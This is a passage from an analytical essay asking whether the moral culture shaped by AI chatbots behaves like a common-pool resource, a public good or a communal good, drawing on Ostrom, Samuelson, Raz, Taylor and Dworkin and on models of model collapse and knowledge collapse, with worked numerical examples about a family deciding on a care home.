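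In *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, Pollock accepted the comparison with traditional commons but stressed that knowledge commons are also "fundamentally different". Hess and Ostrom largely agreed, observing that open access to information generally benefits the public, whereas open access to a pasture can ruin it. A writer who cites them to show that AI depletes moral knowledge has therefore confused their method of studying a resource with a claim about what type of resource it is.

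### A sink at one instant and over time

The best reply to the objection that nobody uses up a norm comes from the theory of sinks, which are resources that people use by putting something into them. McKean's table of goods lists an environmental sink twice, as a public good at a given instant and as a common-pool resource over time. On any one afternoon, a factory's smoke may disperse without affecting anyone else's use of the air. But if pollution arrives faster than air and water can clear it, they are degraded for later users.

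The point also applies to bridges, which McKean mentions as well as pollution. An uncrowded bridge carries one lorry without delaying the next, so at that moment one user doesn't subtract from another's use. But each crossing wears the bridge a little, and it can bear only so much weight over its lifetime before it crumbles.

An online forum can deteriorate in the same way. Suppose its moderators can check 100 doubtful posts a day. If 80 arrive, the moderators check them all and the forum is as good the next morning. If chatbots raise the number to 150, the moderators miss 50 a day, and after thirty days readers have to sort through 1,500 unchecked posts. No single post would appear to harm anyone when it went up.

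Scale therefore matters a great deal. Hess and Ostrom note that the physical character of a resource can stay constant until a new technology arrives, such as chainsaws in forests or gigantic trawlers in fisheries. A defender of the common-pool view can argue similarly that a culture may easily absorb the opinions of thousands of newspaper columnists who disagree with one another, yet have trouble with a few models that give millions of people similar answers.

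Trust fits this pattern well. Suppose a neighbour sends the daughter a kind message after her father moves into the care home. She values it partly because she assumes he put some effort into it. If he had a chatbot write it, he benefits from an assumption that other people's sincere messages have built up. He takes nothing from anybody at that moment, and a second neighbour can benefit from the same assumption an hour later. But once the daughter has spotted a few such messages, she will probably discount every kind message, including those people wrote themselves. Each person who passed off a chatbot's words as his own benefited from her trust and left less of it for everyone else.

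That is subtraction in the ordinary sense. It happens only if the neighbour hides the chatbot's help, because if he admits it he is not exploiting her assumption. It also depends on how quickly trust recovers. People might soon rely on another sign of effort, such as a visit, which would make the loss temporary.

Moral disagreement is a harder case. At any one time, the daughter and a thousand other people can all consider the argument for keeping a parent at home without weakening it. But if models mostly favour care homes, people may hear that argument less often, and after twenty years few may be left who can make it from experience. That loss would build up over time, as McKean's distinction requires.

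But it is less clear that anyone has used up disagreement. If the daughter asks a chatbot instead of her aunt, who nursed two parents at home, she takes nothing from the stock of opinions, but she gives the aunt one less occasion to add to it. For disagreement to work like a sink, the chatbots' answers would have to do some damage of their own, for example by making the aunt's view seem so eccentric that she stops mentioning it. A culture can absorb a good deal of uniform advice while people still hear from relatives like the aunt, but nobody knows how much would be too much.

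### A model in which sensible choices leave everyone worse off

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) formulates the overuse argument mathematically. The paper is about the quality of work rather than values, but it shows what an overuse problem with AI would require.

In the model, people from a large population meet in random pairs to produce something together, as two students might write up an assignment. Each person can do their share of the work themselves, have AI do it, or do nothing. The effort of doing it yourself subtracts c_h from your payoff, using AI subtracts a smaller amount, c_a, and doing nothing subtracts nothing. A share of human work adds b/2 to each partner's payoff, and a share of AI work adds a/2. People gradually copy strategies with above-average payoffs.

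Without AI, a person who works spends effort c_h and gets back only b/2, because the other half of the benefit goes to their partner. People therefore work only if b > 2c_h. Baumann and colleagues use the example of b = 4.5 and c_h = 2. A worker gets back 2.25 for an effort of 2, so everybody works. Each person also gets 2.25 from their partner's work, and so ends up with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5.

Suppose an AI becomes available that costs c_a = 1.5 to use. While hardly anyone uses it, its work is as good as a person's, so the first person to adopt it gets 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.0. Others see this and adopt it too.

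As they do, the AI gets worse through what researchers call model collapse. When developers train new models on the output of earlier ones, unusual material tends to disappear first, and the models lose variety and accuracy. Baumann and colleagues represent this with the equation

a = b − mx,

where x is the share of people using AI and m is the severity of the collapse. With m = 2, the payoffs work out like this:

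| Share using AI | Payoff from doing the work | Payoff from using AI | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The average payoff is highest when 12.5% of people use AI. As with a fishery, the best amount of use is more than zero. But people keep switching, because an individual still does better with AI at 12.5% and even at 25%. They stop at 50%, where the payoffs with and without AI are equal and everyone is worse off than before AI arrived. A single person who went back to doing the work without AI would gain nothing.

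The result does not depend on these particular numbers or on quality falling in a straight line. Wherever a stable mixture of human and AI work remains, people must do equally well by choosing either, so b − a = 2(c_h − c_a). In the example, a share of AI work saves its user 0.5 in effort but is worth 1 less than a share of human work. The user bears half of that loss, which cancels out the saving, and the partner bears the other half and gets nothing in return. With half the population using AI, the average loss is 0.25.

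AI does not reduce welfare in every case. It always helps with tasks that nobody would do without it, such as transcribing routine meetings. For tasks people would do anyway, if the collapse is weak, everyone switches to AI and the average payoff changes by c_h − c_a − m. With m = 0.4 in the example, everyone gains 0.1. But Baumann and colleagues add that habits may carry over between tasks, so someone who gets used to AI for routine work may start using it for work where it does harm.

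The main uncertainty is how strong model collapse is outside the laboratory. Models have improved greatly while AI-written text has spread across the internet, so other advances have so far outweighed any damage from it. The equation also makes quality depend only on how many people use AI now. If they all stopped, quality would recover at once, as a radio band does when stations stop broadcasting. Damage to training data could last much longer, although developers might limit it by filtering out AI text. Baumann and colleagues recommend labelling such text to make this possible.

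### What carries over from quality to values

Some of the model's assumptions transfer easily. Asking a chatbot takes less effort than arguing at length with an aunt. If the daughter thinks hard about what she owes her father, her brother benefits from her reasons, so she has too little incentive to do it, much like a partner in the model.

Baumann and colleagues assume that AI work is never better than human work and that everybody agrees on what counts as better. Neither assumption fits the value environment well. A chatbot might well give the daughter wiser advice than her family would. Losing a norm doesn't always harm society, either. If people stop shaming families who use care homes, many would say the value environment has improved. Someone who already shares an AI model's outlook may be pleased to see it spread, whereas in the mathematical model everyone suffers from the decline.

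People also have to see who is doing well before they can copy them. A student can find out a classmate's mark, but it is much harder to know whether a neighbour made the right decision about his mother. The shift to AI for moral questions might therefore follow convenience or fashion more than results.

The feedback loop is probably weaker too. Later models could pick up moral opinions from text that earlier models influenced, and so become more uniform. But developers choose a model's value settings deliberately, so they could correct this drift or make it worse. By Baumann and colleagues' reasoning, collapse is likely to be weak when AI output stays private or mainly supports a human decision. They give medical diagnosis as an example, and a private conversation about a care home looks similar, unless the developer trains on it. Also, even without AI, people would think about what to do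 for an ailing parent. Moral advice might therefore be one of the tasks for which everyone ends up using AI and welfare could either rise or fall as a result.

Another gap is that the AI deteriorates in this model, whereas in the common-pool view a society's norms do. The mathematics shows how people who each act sensibly could damage something they all rely on, but whether norms behave this way is an empirical question.

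### Pollution, neglect and subtraction

A critic could accept every harm described so far and still deny that the value environment is a common-pool resource. When a skipper lands a fish, no one else can catch it. Polluting a lake or letting a library fall into disrepair makes the resource worse, but the critic would say that none of it has been consumed. If such damage counted as subtraction, "subtractable" would just mean "capable of getting worse", which is true of almost everything.

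The objection is strongest against Garrido-Merchán, who defines a resource as subtractable if uncontrolled use or insufficient provision would degrade it. By that definition, even weather forecasts are subtractable, because they would soon deteriorate if governments stopped paying for satellites. If neglect counts as subtraction, every public good that needs upkeep becomes a common-pool resource, and the definition no longer distinguishes overuse from underprovision.

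Pollution is different, and the common-pool view explains it well. Hess and Ostrom list pollution, along with congestion and overuse, among the problems of common-pool resources. When one factory uses some of a river's capacity to absorb waste, less is left for the next factory downstream. The neighbour with the chatbot similarly uses up some of the daughter's trust.

One practical way to tell neglect from subtraction is to ask whether the resource would last longer with fewer users. Forecasts would decline just as fast with a thousand readers as with a million. But the daughter's trust would last longer if fewer people took advantage of it, and the forum would stay readable if fewer people filled it with machine-written posts.

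Wikipedia's lost contributors are a borderline case, but it seems more accurate to say that AI has worsened an existing underprovision problem than to call the loss subtraction. The same is true of the aunt whom nobody asks any more. When a chatbot answers a question from Wikipedia, the article remains intact, but a reader who might have become an editor never visits the site. A defender of the common-pool view could call this subtraction over time, because the developer's use of Wikipedia has in a sense left less for future readers. By that reasoning, however, a newspaper would become subtractable whenever television reported its stories and took away its readers.

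## The case that the value environment is a public good

If AI harms a culture mainly through neglect, as when nobody asks the aunt any more, then the value environment looks more like a public good than a fishery. Honesty is perhaps the clearest example. A woman who lives among mostly honest people can believe the night nurse about how her father slept, and buy a used car without suspecting every word of the advertisement. Her reliance on other people's honesty leaves no less of it for her brother. It is also hard to keep the benefit from people who do nothing to earn it, since even a habitual liar hears the truth from nearly everyone he meets. Tolerance is similar. A member of an unpopular religion can worship in peace because his neighbours put up with it, even if he would not put up with theirs.

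But a nurse who contributes honesty by admitting that the father fell on her shift may face an unpleasant conversation, while much of the benefit goes to strangers, who can be a little less suspicious of nurses. The danger is therefore that a society produces too little honesty, not that people rely on it too much. On this view, the neighbour who passed off a chatbot's message as his own damaged the daughter's trust by failing to contribute honesty, whereas believing what she told him would have done no harm.

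### When more of a public good is worth its cost

Samuelson's theory includes a rule for how much of a public good to provide. A society should provide more as long as the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (what each person gains from a little more of it) exceeds the marginal cost. At the best amount, the two are equal:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

The same rule applies to bread. Buchanan points out in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that everyone else values your loaf at zero, so the sum is just your own valuation.

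Suppose that five neighbours could make it normal to talk frankly about looking after an ailing parent, perhaps by paying someone to run meetings. The meetings cost 5. Four of the neighbours value the change at 4, 3, 2 and 1. The fifth thinks families should keep such troubles to themselves, and the change would make her worse off by 3. The sum is

4 + 3 + 2 + 1 − 3 = 7,

which is more than 5, so the change is worth providing. Yet nobody would buy it alone, since even the keenest neighbour values it at only 4. Together, the four supporters could pay for the meetings, give the fifth neighbour 3 to make up for her loss, and still be 2 better off.

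Now suppose she minds twice as much, so her valuation is −6. The sum falls to 4, which is less than the cost. The supporters gain 10 between them, but the meetings and fair compensation would cost 11, so they should drop the idea.

In practice, nobody can look these numbers up. Supporters have the usual reason to understate theirs, and an opponent who minds by 3 can block the meetings by claiming to mind by 6. The rule also requires only that the supporters could compensate her, so they may not actually do it. Bergstrom (1993) adds in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* that this simple form of the rule assumes taxes do not distort people's choices. If raising 5 in taxes discouraged work worth another 3, the true cost would be 8, and even the first version of the meetings would fail.

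### One person's public good is another's public bad

Some people oppose even ordinary public goods, as pacifists oppose national defence. Opposition is much more common with values, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. If chatbots make care homes seem more acceptable, an exhausted daughter may feel relieved, while her aunt may feel that society has become colder. Neither can opt out of living with the new norm. Economists call a harm that reaches everybody a public bad, and the same change can be a public good for the daughter and a public bad for the aunt.

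This problem arises in *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett's book on global public goods, which are public goods that benefit people in all countries. Barrett argued that protecting human rights is a global public good because people everywhere sympathise with the victims of abuses. In a review with the same title, Anomaly (2009) replied that if the harm to the rest of the world comes from knowing about abuses, then covering up massacres might be a cheaper way to supply the same good. He added that people who consider female genital mutilation a religious duty may see a ban on it as an evil.

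Anomaly inferred that the benefits of human rights are "relatively excludable", which seems to be a mistake. A man who hates church bells isn't excluded from them. He hears them as loudly as his devout neighbours do and can't get away from them. Anomaly is more convincing when he separates what people collectively desire from what is desirable according to a moral theory. Samuelson's rule measures only desire. If the fifth neighbour's −6 came from contempt for a minority that the others wanted to welcome, the sum would still be 4, and welcoming the minority would still fail the rule.

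The public-good view is therefore most convincing for the parts of the value environment that benefit people on both sides of a disagreement, such as honesty and the habit of listening to opposing views. Both the aunt and the daughter gain from these. The view is weaker for any particular verdict on care homes, which everyone has to live with but only some people welcome.

### Why one model's values are a joint choice

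Disagreement would matter less if each person could buy values separately, like bread. A model that behaves the same way for everyone makes that impossible. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe each possible answer by a list of features, and each person by a list of weights, θₙ, for how much they like or dislike each feature. A single list, the impact vector ψ, records how far the model's answers lean towards each feature on average, compared with choosing between possible answers at random. Person n's welfare is the inner product of the two lists,

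Uₙ = θₙ · ψ,

which means multiplying each weight by the matching lean and adding up the results.

The table gives an example with two features, stress on duty to parents and plain speaking. It shows three people's weights on each feature, and their welfare under two versions of a model. Version A leans towards duty by 0.2 and version B leans away from it by 0.2. Both lean towards plain speaking by 0.1.

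| | Weight on duty | Weight on plain speaking | Welfare under A | Welfare under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aunt** | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| **Daughter** | −1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Brother** | −2 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each person has their own weights, but all three get the same ψ, just as everyone gets the same national defence. Version B has the higher total, but it makes the aunt worse off than random answers would. A developer could insist that nobody fall below zero. With plain speaking unchanged, the best model would then lean away from duty by only 0.05, and the total would be 0.55. The aunt would gain 0.3, and the other two would lose 0.45 between them.

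Wojtowicz and colleagues ran calculations of this kind for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, using 15 features. They tried three ways of combining the preferences: maximising total welfare, following a randomly chosen person, and the standard training method, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer pools the results. Under all three, some people did worse than they would have with random answers. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone prevented this, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose, because protecting a small number of people meant worse outcomes for others. These results are predictions from estimated preferences, and the study did not ask the participants to try the resulting models and rate them.

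The linear formula leaves out the combined effect of answers on the value environment because it adds up the value of each answer separately. An answer that stresses duty is therefore worth the same to the aunt whether the model gives it to ten people or to everybody. Wojtowicz and colleagues can add features to capture more complicated tastes, but no feature of a single answer can measure a society's loss of variety in opinion. The weights are also fixed, so the formula can't account for people coming to like what a model keeps telling them. Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that the features may miss things people care about, and leave open who should set the floors.

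Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, contains a practical version of the joint choice. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic's main example is a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Most people who ask are curious or worried about safety, so Claude should answer, even though a few may mean harm. The same reasoning applies to a question about care homes, except that the 1,000 people may disagree about which answer is harmful.

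Personalization weakens the argument considerably. If the value settings ψ can differ between users, the aunt can have version A and the daughter version B, and the values in their conversations become more like a private good, such as bread. But people who never change the defaults still share the developer's choices. The value environment also stays shared, because the aunt can't choose a personal version of the society in which her niece and everyone else have been asking for advice.

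### Shared understanding as a by-product

The five neighbours set out to improve their value environment, but much of what is good in one is a by-product. When the daughter reads about dementia, visits two care homes and argues with her aunt, she wants an answer for her own father, but she also learns things that she later passes on to friends. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how AI could interrupt this process.

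In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which is the same for everybody, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. A doctor, for example, needs to understand diseases as well as her patient's symptoms, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowing the symptoms alone is useless. When people make an effort to learn, they get a private signal about their own circumstances and also produce a "thin" public signal, which adds slightly to the general knowledge the next generation inherits. One person's addition makes no noticeable difference to the total, so people consider only the private signal when deciding how much effort to make.

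When AI gives the daughter advice about her own circumstances, she has less reason to work things out herself. This weakens both the private signal and the public one, which she produced only as a by-product. General knowledge has the opposite effect, because the more she understands about dementia, the more she gains from studying her father's case.

The stock of general knowledge changes from one generation to the next according to

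1/X′ = 1/(X + P) + S.

Here X is the precision of general knowledge now, P is what everybody's effort adds to it, S is how much the world then changes, which makes old knowledge less accurate, and X′ is what the next generation inherits. Suppose X = 1, P = 1 and S = 0.5. Effort raises precision to 2, and since 1/2 + 0.5 = 1, the next generation inherits 1 again. If AI cuts P to 0.5, the next generation inherits 0.86. If P stayed at 0.5, the stock would eventually settle at about 0.78. But a smaller stock of general knowledge makes effort less rewarding, so people try less and the stock shrinks further.

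In the model, how far knowledge declines depends mainly on the elasticity of effort, meaning how strongly effort responds to its reward. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about 34%. Below 4, knowledge stops declining before it reaches zero, but it settles at a lower level when AI is more accurate. Above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge eventually loses all of it, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, while one that starts with enough can stay at a high level. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed to avoid collapse, and beyond a critical accuracy no amount is enough.

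When general knowledge is already scarce, maintaining a stock X takes effort proportional to X², and people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the elasticity. The threshold is 4 because the two exponents are equal there. If ε is 6 and the stock falls to a tenth, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a hundredth, but the effort people supply falls to a thousandth.

Under some technical conditions, welfare is highest at a level of AI accuracy short of perfect. Beyond that level, people lose more from the decline in general knowledge than they gain from better advice. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who reduces the accuracy of the AI's advice. If necessary, the regulator would first suppress the advice entirely until general knowledge recovered, and would then permanently cap its accuracy. By contrast, sharing human knowledge more widely always raises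 welfare in the basic model.

The general knowledge in this model is a public good. Nobody uses it up by learning it, and it declines only because the world changes and people do too little to keep up. A cap on AI accuracy would give people a reason to add to general knowledge. Unlike a catch limit in a fishery, it would not restrict how much they could draw on it.

Moral understanding only partly fits the model, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that general knowledge can be right or wrong and that everyone gains when it is more accurate. This is plausible for knowledge of what dementia does to people and what carers tend to regret, but much less clear for views about what children owe their parents. Even so, a society could keep all its moral principles and gradually lose the practical understanding needed to apply them.

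### How much less would people try?

Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical, and they did not estimate the elasticity that determines whether collapse occurs. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the whole argument depends on this number, and call it the most important thing for future research to measure. They argue that doctors and lawyers keep up their knowledge because of licensing, liability and professional pride, even when a machine answers well. Effort may fall quickly where nobody monitors it and people see it only as a means to an end. Some fields could then be at risk of collapse while others are safe. Family decisions might go either way, because no licensing board checks how carefully people think about a parent's future, but many would agonise over it whatever a chatbot told them.

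Kallel and El Louadi propose to measure the response by comparing workplaces or regions that adopt AI at different times. This would be valuable, but they define the elasticity as the response of effort to the accuracy of AI, whereas the threshold of 4 in the original model applies to the response of effort to the reward for effort. We could not tell from a good estimate of the first which side of 4 a society is on. Contributions can also move to private channels, where they are harder to measure. Kallel and El Louadi note that this may have happened to some of the discussion on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers where activity fell after the release of ChatGPT. They also suggest testing whether AI advice gets worse as general knowledge declines. That would test their own simplified version of the model better than the original, in which the accuracy of AI stays constant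 while general knowledge collapses.

Another objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are open to all biologists. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this. When they let AI add a fixed amount of general knowledge, total collapse becomes impossible, but the stock still falls as personal advice gets more accurate. The disagreement is about whether the advances that improve personal advice could also add enough general knowledge to make the stock rise. That seems quite possible in biology and mathematics, but it is harder to judge for the value environment. A chatbot can summarise what thousands of carers have written and may find patterns that none of them saw, but it has no first-hand experience of nursing a parent to add.

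Kallel and El Louadi's remaining objections matter less here. They consider their most fundamental objection to be that the model sorts all knowledge into two fixed types, so it cannot account for new kinds of skill, such as judging a machine's output. If they are right, the model overstates the loss, but general knowledge is a public good either way. They also recall Socrates' fear in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would ruin memory, although they concede that AI, unlike writing, can take over the reasoning itself. Finally, they doubt that any developer would agree to make its product less accurate, and would rather strengthen universities, professional bodies and open repositories.

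They call learning "a public good" and in the next sentence call its decline a "tragedy of the cognitive commons", with a reference to Hardin. Mikeda's work on creative diversity contains the same confusion. Hardin's herders ruin a pasture by using it, whereas the daughter does no harm to general knowledge by drawing on it. Kallel and El Louadi favour getting people to contribute more and making their contributions easier to use, which would be an odd remedy for an overgrazed pasture.

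### How the contributions add up

A society may have too little of a public good because nobody makes one large effort or because millions of people each fail to make a small one, and the remedies differ. Barrett's book distinguishes five kinds of global public good by how supply depends on individual efforts. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduced his classification. The last column of the table below suggests what each kind might look like for AI values.

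| Kind | Supply depends on | Barrett's example | Possible case in AI values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single best effort** | The best effort that anyone makes | Defence against asteroids | A published method for making models more honest |
| **Weakest link** | The weakest effort | Eradicating a disease | Trust that no popular chatbot poses as a human |
| **Aggregate effort** | The total of all efforts | Slowing climate change | The range of moral experience that people talk about |
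| **Mutual restraint** | Everyone holding back | Not using nuclear weapons | Developers not using models to spread their own politics |
| **Coordination** | Everyone doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | A common label for messages written by AI |

Aggregate effort best describes how ordinary people contribute. Millions of conversations like the one between the daughter and her aunt affect a culture, though any one of them makes almost no difference. The size of the contributor also matters. Anomaly points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate, and a chatbot with a few thousand users probably has too little influence to affect a culture. The three or four most popular models are more like the largest emitters.

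The weakest-link description mostly doesn't fit the value environment. A tolerant culture can survive one intolerant chatbot, whereas a disease can spread again from the one country that fails to eliminate it. Coordination suits labels and disclosure standards, which work better when everyone uses the same ones. Coordinating on values themselves would be a bad aim, because if everyone held the same moral views, no one could learn from disagreement.

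Mutual restraint probably best describes the situation of developers. AI Impacts applied the idea to governments that might one day control an AI far more capable than any human. Each government could be tempted to give the system values that favour its own country or its leaders' allies, so everybody's safety would depend on all of them refraining. Developers face a milder version of this problem, because one that refuses to flatter its customers may lose some of them to a competitor that flatters them. Barrett considers agreements of this kind hard to enforce. AI Impacts takes some hope from the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 without a world government, even when breaking it would have brought a military advantage.

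Something can require restraint without being a common-pool resource. Peace requires countries to refrain from using nuclear weapons, but one person living in peace does not leave less of it for others. So even if developers must hold back, it does not follow that the value environment is subtractable.

### AI safety as a precedent

The argument that AI safety is a public good is already fairly well developed, and much of it carries over to values. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue that developers will invest too little in safety because they pay all the costs while everyone shares the benefits. Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish the good from the tools that supply it. A company can keep a safety test secret, and the engineers who run it can't work on two projects at once, but a lower risk of disaster protects everybody.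 Similarly, a test of whether models give balanced moral advice could be a private product, even if the more open-minded society it helped create was a public good.

Their discussion comes closest to the value environment when they consider human agency, meaning people's ability to make meaningful choices and keep control of their lives, as a possible universal good. They suggest that its loss would affect all of humanity. This is only partly convincing, since one person can lose agency while others keep it. If an algorithm decides a warehouse worker's shifts, she loses some control over her life, but her manager may lose none. The public part is the general expectation that people should make important decisions for themselves, which protects her even if she has never thought about it.

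Blomquist and colleagues apply three of Barrett's kinds of public good to AI safety. Shared standards for assessing safety depend on everyone's combined effort, basic monitoring has to reach the weakest jurisdictions, and a technical breakthrough has to succeed only once. They also mention an actor that gains so much from a public good that it will pay for it whatever others do. If one of the five neighbours had valued the frank meetings at 6, he would have paid the 5 himself and the others would have had them free, but he would also have chosen the topics. Similarly, a government or large company that supplied a better value environment by itself would follow its own idea of "better", even if the result was a public bad for some people.

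The Oxford paper acknowledges that calling safety a global public good may make it everyone's responsibility, and so excuse the few companies and governments that could do most about it. It also acknowledges that the language of shared benefit can hide that powerful countries wrote the terms. Both dangers seem greater with values than with safety, because almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophic accident, but people disagree about whether society should be more traditional or more liberal.

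### What one developer has promised

Anthropic has promised to supply some of this public good voluntarily. In the constitution, it warns that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an "outsized effect on society". Claude should therefore help people reason well, and avoid encouraging excessive dependence on AI or a "homogenization of views". It should not tell even white lies, partly because a healthy information ecosystem requires AI that people can trust. Where a customer's wishes conflict with the interests of outsiders, who would include the brother who has never used a chatbot, Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but obeys the safety codes that protect others.

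Some of these promises are good for business. Anthropic observes that a lie that seemed kind in one conversation could damage trust in Claude everywhere, and customers have a reason to choose a model they trust. Anthropic gets no such reward for helping to preserve variety of opinion, because people who use rival models or none at all benefit just as much, and Anthropic can't charge them for it. The theory of public goods therefore suggests that competition is more likely to weaken the promise to preserve variety than the promise not to lie. Businesses that build products on Claude can already turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics. Anthropic's example is an app for practising debates, which is harmless because users know they are getting one side.

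The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic intends, but it doesn't show whether Claude's users end up with more varied views. Balance may not be enough to achieve that. If the daughter and a million other people all get the same fair summary of the case for and against care homes, the summary pushes none of them towards either side, but they may all consider the same points and miss the same ones, including the different point the aunt would have made.

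## The case that none of the four types fits a shared moral culture

The common-pool view and the public-good view disagree about whether use wears a moral culture down, but both assume that each person receives its benefits separately. Two groups of critics think, for independent reasons, that the four types fit a moral culture badly. Some philosophers hold that certain goods exist only when people share them, so nobody can divide their benefits among individuals. Some economists and commons scholars hold that the type of almost any good depends on technology, law and how people choose to define it.

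### Goods that exist only in being shared

Suppose a family holds a party for the father's eightieth birthday, and the evening goes well. The cake is a private good, and the music is a toll good because the host can keep passers-by out. The conviviality is harder to classify, because nobody can take a portion of it home, and a guest who ate the same cake and heard the same music alone would have none.

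The example of conviviality comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987), he asked whether people could have human rights to things like peace and economic development. *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* (Marmor, 2001) explains that Waldron thought nobody could have an individual right to a communal good, because a right protects one person's interest, considered on its own, while a communal good has worth for the members of a group "considered together".

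A communal good takes more than one person to enjoy. Marmor separates this feature from two others that people often confuse with it. Some goods, such as national defence, take many people to produce, though a hermit could enjoy being defended. Others, such as street lights, benefit many people at once, though one person could install a light and a lone walker could enjoy it.

Denise Réaume, another legal philosopher, called such goods "participatory". *Rights and Participatory Goods* (Morauta 2005) sets out the standard definition, on which a participatory good consists of an activity that requires more than one person. Conviviality consists of the guests' talk and laughter, whereas music is something a band produces and the guests listen to. The usual examples are friendship and speaking one's native language with others. Morauta claims only that some aspects of these goods fit the definition.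 That seems wise, since a person can also enjoy her native language alone with a novel.

Charles Taylor's essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" challenges the assumption that every good ultimately belongs to some individual. Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, traces the argument to a distinction between plain events and meaning events. When a woman raises her glass to her brother, the movement of her arm is a plain event. The toast is a meaning event, possible only because the guests share certain customs. Her brother's pleasure in being toasted therefore depends on a culture that has toasts.

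He can have the pleasure of being toasted only through that culture. A bus, by contrast, is a replaceable means of getting to town, because someone who misses it can take a train. Taylor concluded that if such experiences are worth having, the cultures behind them are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves". As Hoipkemier (2018) summarises him, a common good in the strict sense is good "for us", rather than simply for me and for you.

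Joseph Raz made a related argument about tolerance in "Right-Based Moralities", an essay in Frey's collection *Utility and Rights* (1984). He distinguished goods that happen to be public from goods that are public by nature, which he called "collective goods". A town's water supply may be public because the pipes have no valves for cutting off single houses, but engineers could add them. A tolerant society, by contrast, is a collective good. A man's friends can stop tolerating him, but how much he benefits from living among generally tolerant people depends on his own character and interests, and others can't control that except by expelling him.

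Raz also thought that some collective goods are valuable in themselves, even though he accepted that all value must come from what things contribute to human life. A classical utilitarian, for example, values a painting for the sensations it causes, which a drug might cause just as well. Raz replied that a life enriched by paintings contains real paintings, so their existence is part of what makes that life good. He argued that some collective goods are similarly part of an autonomous life. In the *Right‐Based Moralities* chapter of his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*, he reasoned that autonomy requires acceptable options to choose from, and that a society must provide collective goods for people to have those options.

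### What adding up leaves out

Some arithmetic shows how much of this an economist would have to accept. Suppose each guest gets 1 unit of enjoyment from the company of each other guest. With ten people at the party, each gets 9, and the total is 90. The benefits can therefore be added up, but they are harder to credit to individual guests. If the aunt leaves, she loses 9 and the nine others lose 1 each, so the total falls by 18. If we credited every guest with the 18 units that would be lost if they left, the credits would come to 180, twice the actual total.

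This does not yet show that communal goods are special. A left shoe and a right shoe are each worth little alone, and nobody can say how much of the pair's value belongs to the left one.

A better test is to imagine that each guest went to a separate party where the other nine people were hired actors, good enough to fool anyone. Each guest would still report 9, and the ten reports would still add up to 90, but there would have been no conviviality among friends. The guests valued one another's company, and the sum of their feelings doesn't show whether they had it. An economist can fairly reply that they would have paid much less if they had known about the actors, but the economist then concedes that the thing to be valued is a relationship between the guests, which none of them could have had separately.

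Waldron's stronger claim, that a communal good is good for the group rather than for its members, is harder to defend. Marmor points out that a party's conviviality is good for the guests, not for the party itself. The same seems true of cultures. If nobody past, present or future benefited from a moral culture, it is hard to see why anyone should preserve it. This objection does not affect the more modest claim that individuals can get some of a culture's benefits only together.

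### A culture that shapes the preferences used to value it

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's essay "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" raises a different difficulty, which applies even if every benefit goes to an individual. Dworkin considers the economic case that art is a public good like clean air. Popular songs and thrillers borrow from operas and serious novels, so people who never go to the opera still benefit from it, and perhaps they should help to pay. To decide how much, a government would need to know what the benefit is worth to them.

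Dworkin objected that a culture provides the ideas and tastes people use to decide what things are worth. He distinguished the particular works in a culture from its structure, the framework that lets people value such works. His main example of structure was language. He held that a shared language is neither a private good nor a public good in the economist's sense, because it gives people their ways of valuing and so is not itself something for them to value.

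The party shows the difficulty on a small scale. If families gradually stopped holding such parties, a generation would grow up without attending one. If a researcher asked them at twenty what they would pay for one, most would offer very little. Their low offers would be a result of the loss, and so would be poor evidence that the loss was small.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn's book *Being Good* extends the point from art to morals. Blackburn writes of an "ethical environment", which he describes as "the surrounding climate of ideas about how to live" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Reflecting in the house of moral mirrors*). According to the Centre for Ethics' *The Ethical Environment*, he thinks this environment determines what people find valuable and admirable and how they treat one another. His concept is very close to the value environment. If he is right, people judge their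 ethical environment partly by standards they got from it.

This makes it awkward to measure what AI does to a culture. Suppose a town of 100 adults could keep up a custom of relatives and neighbours helping to nurse old people at home by paying 400 a year for training and relief nurses. Today 60 of the adults would each pay 10, a total of 600, so the scheme passes Samuelson's rule. After ten years of chatbots presenting care homes as the ordinary choice, only 20 adults would each pay 10. The total is now 200, so the same scheme fails the rule even though its cost hasn't changed.

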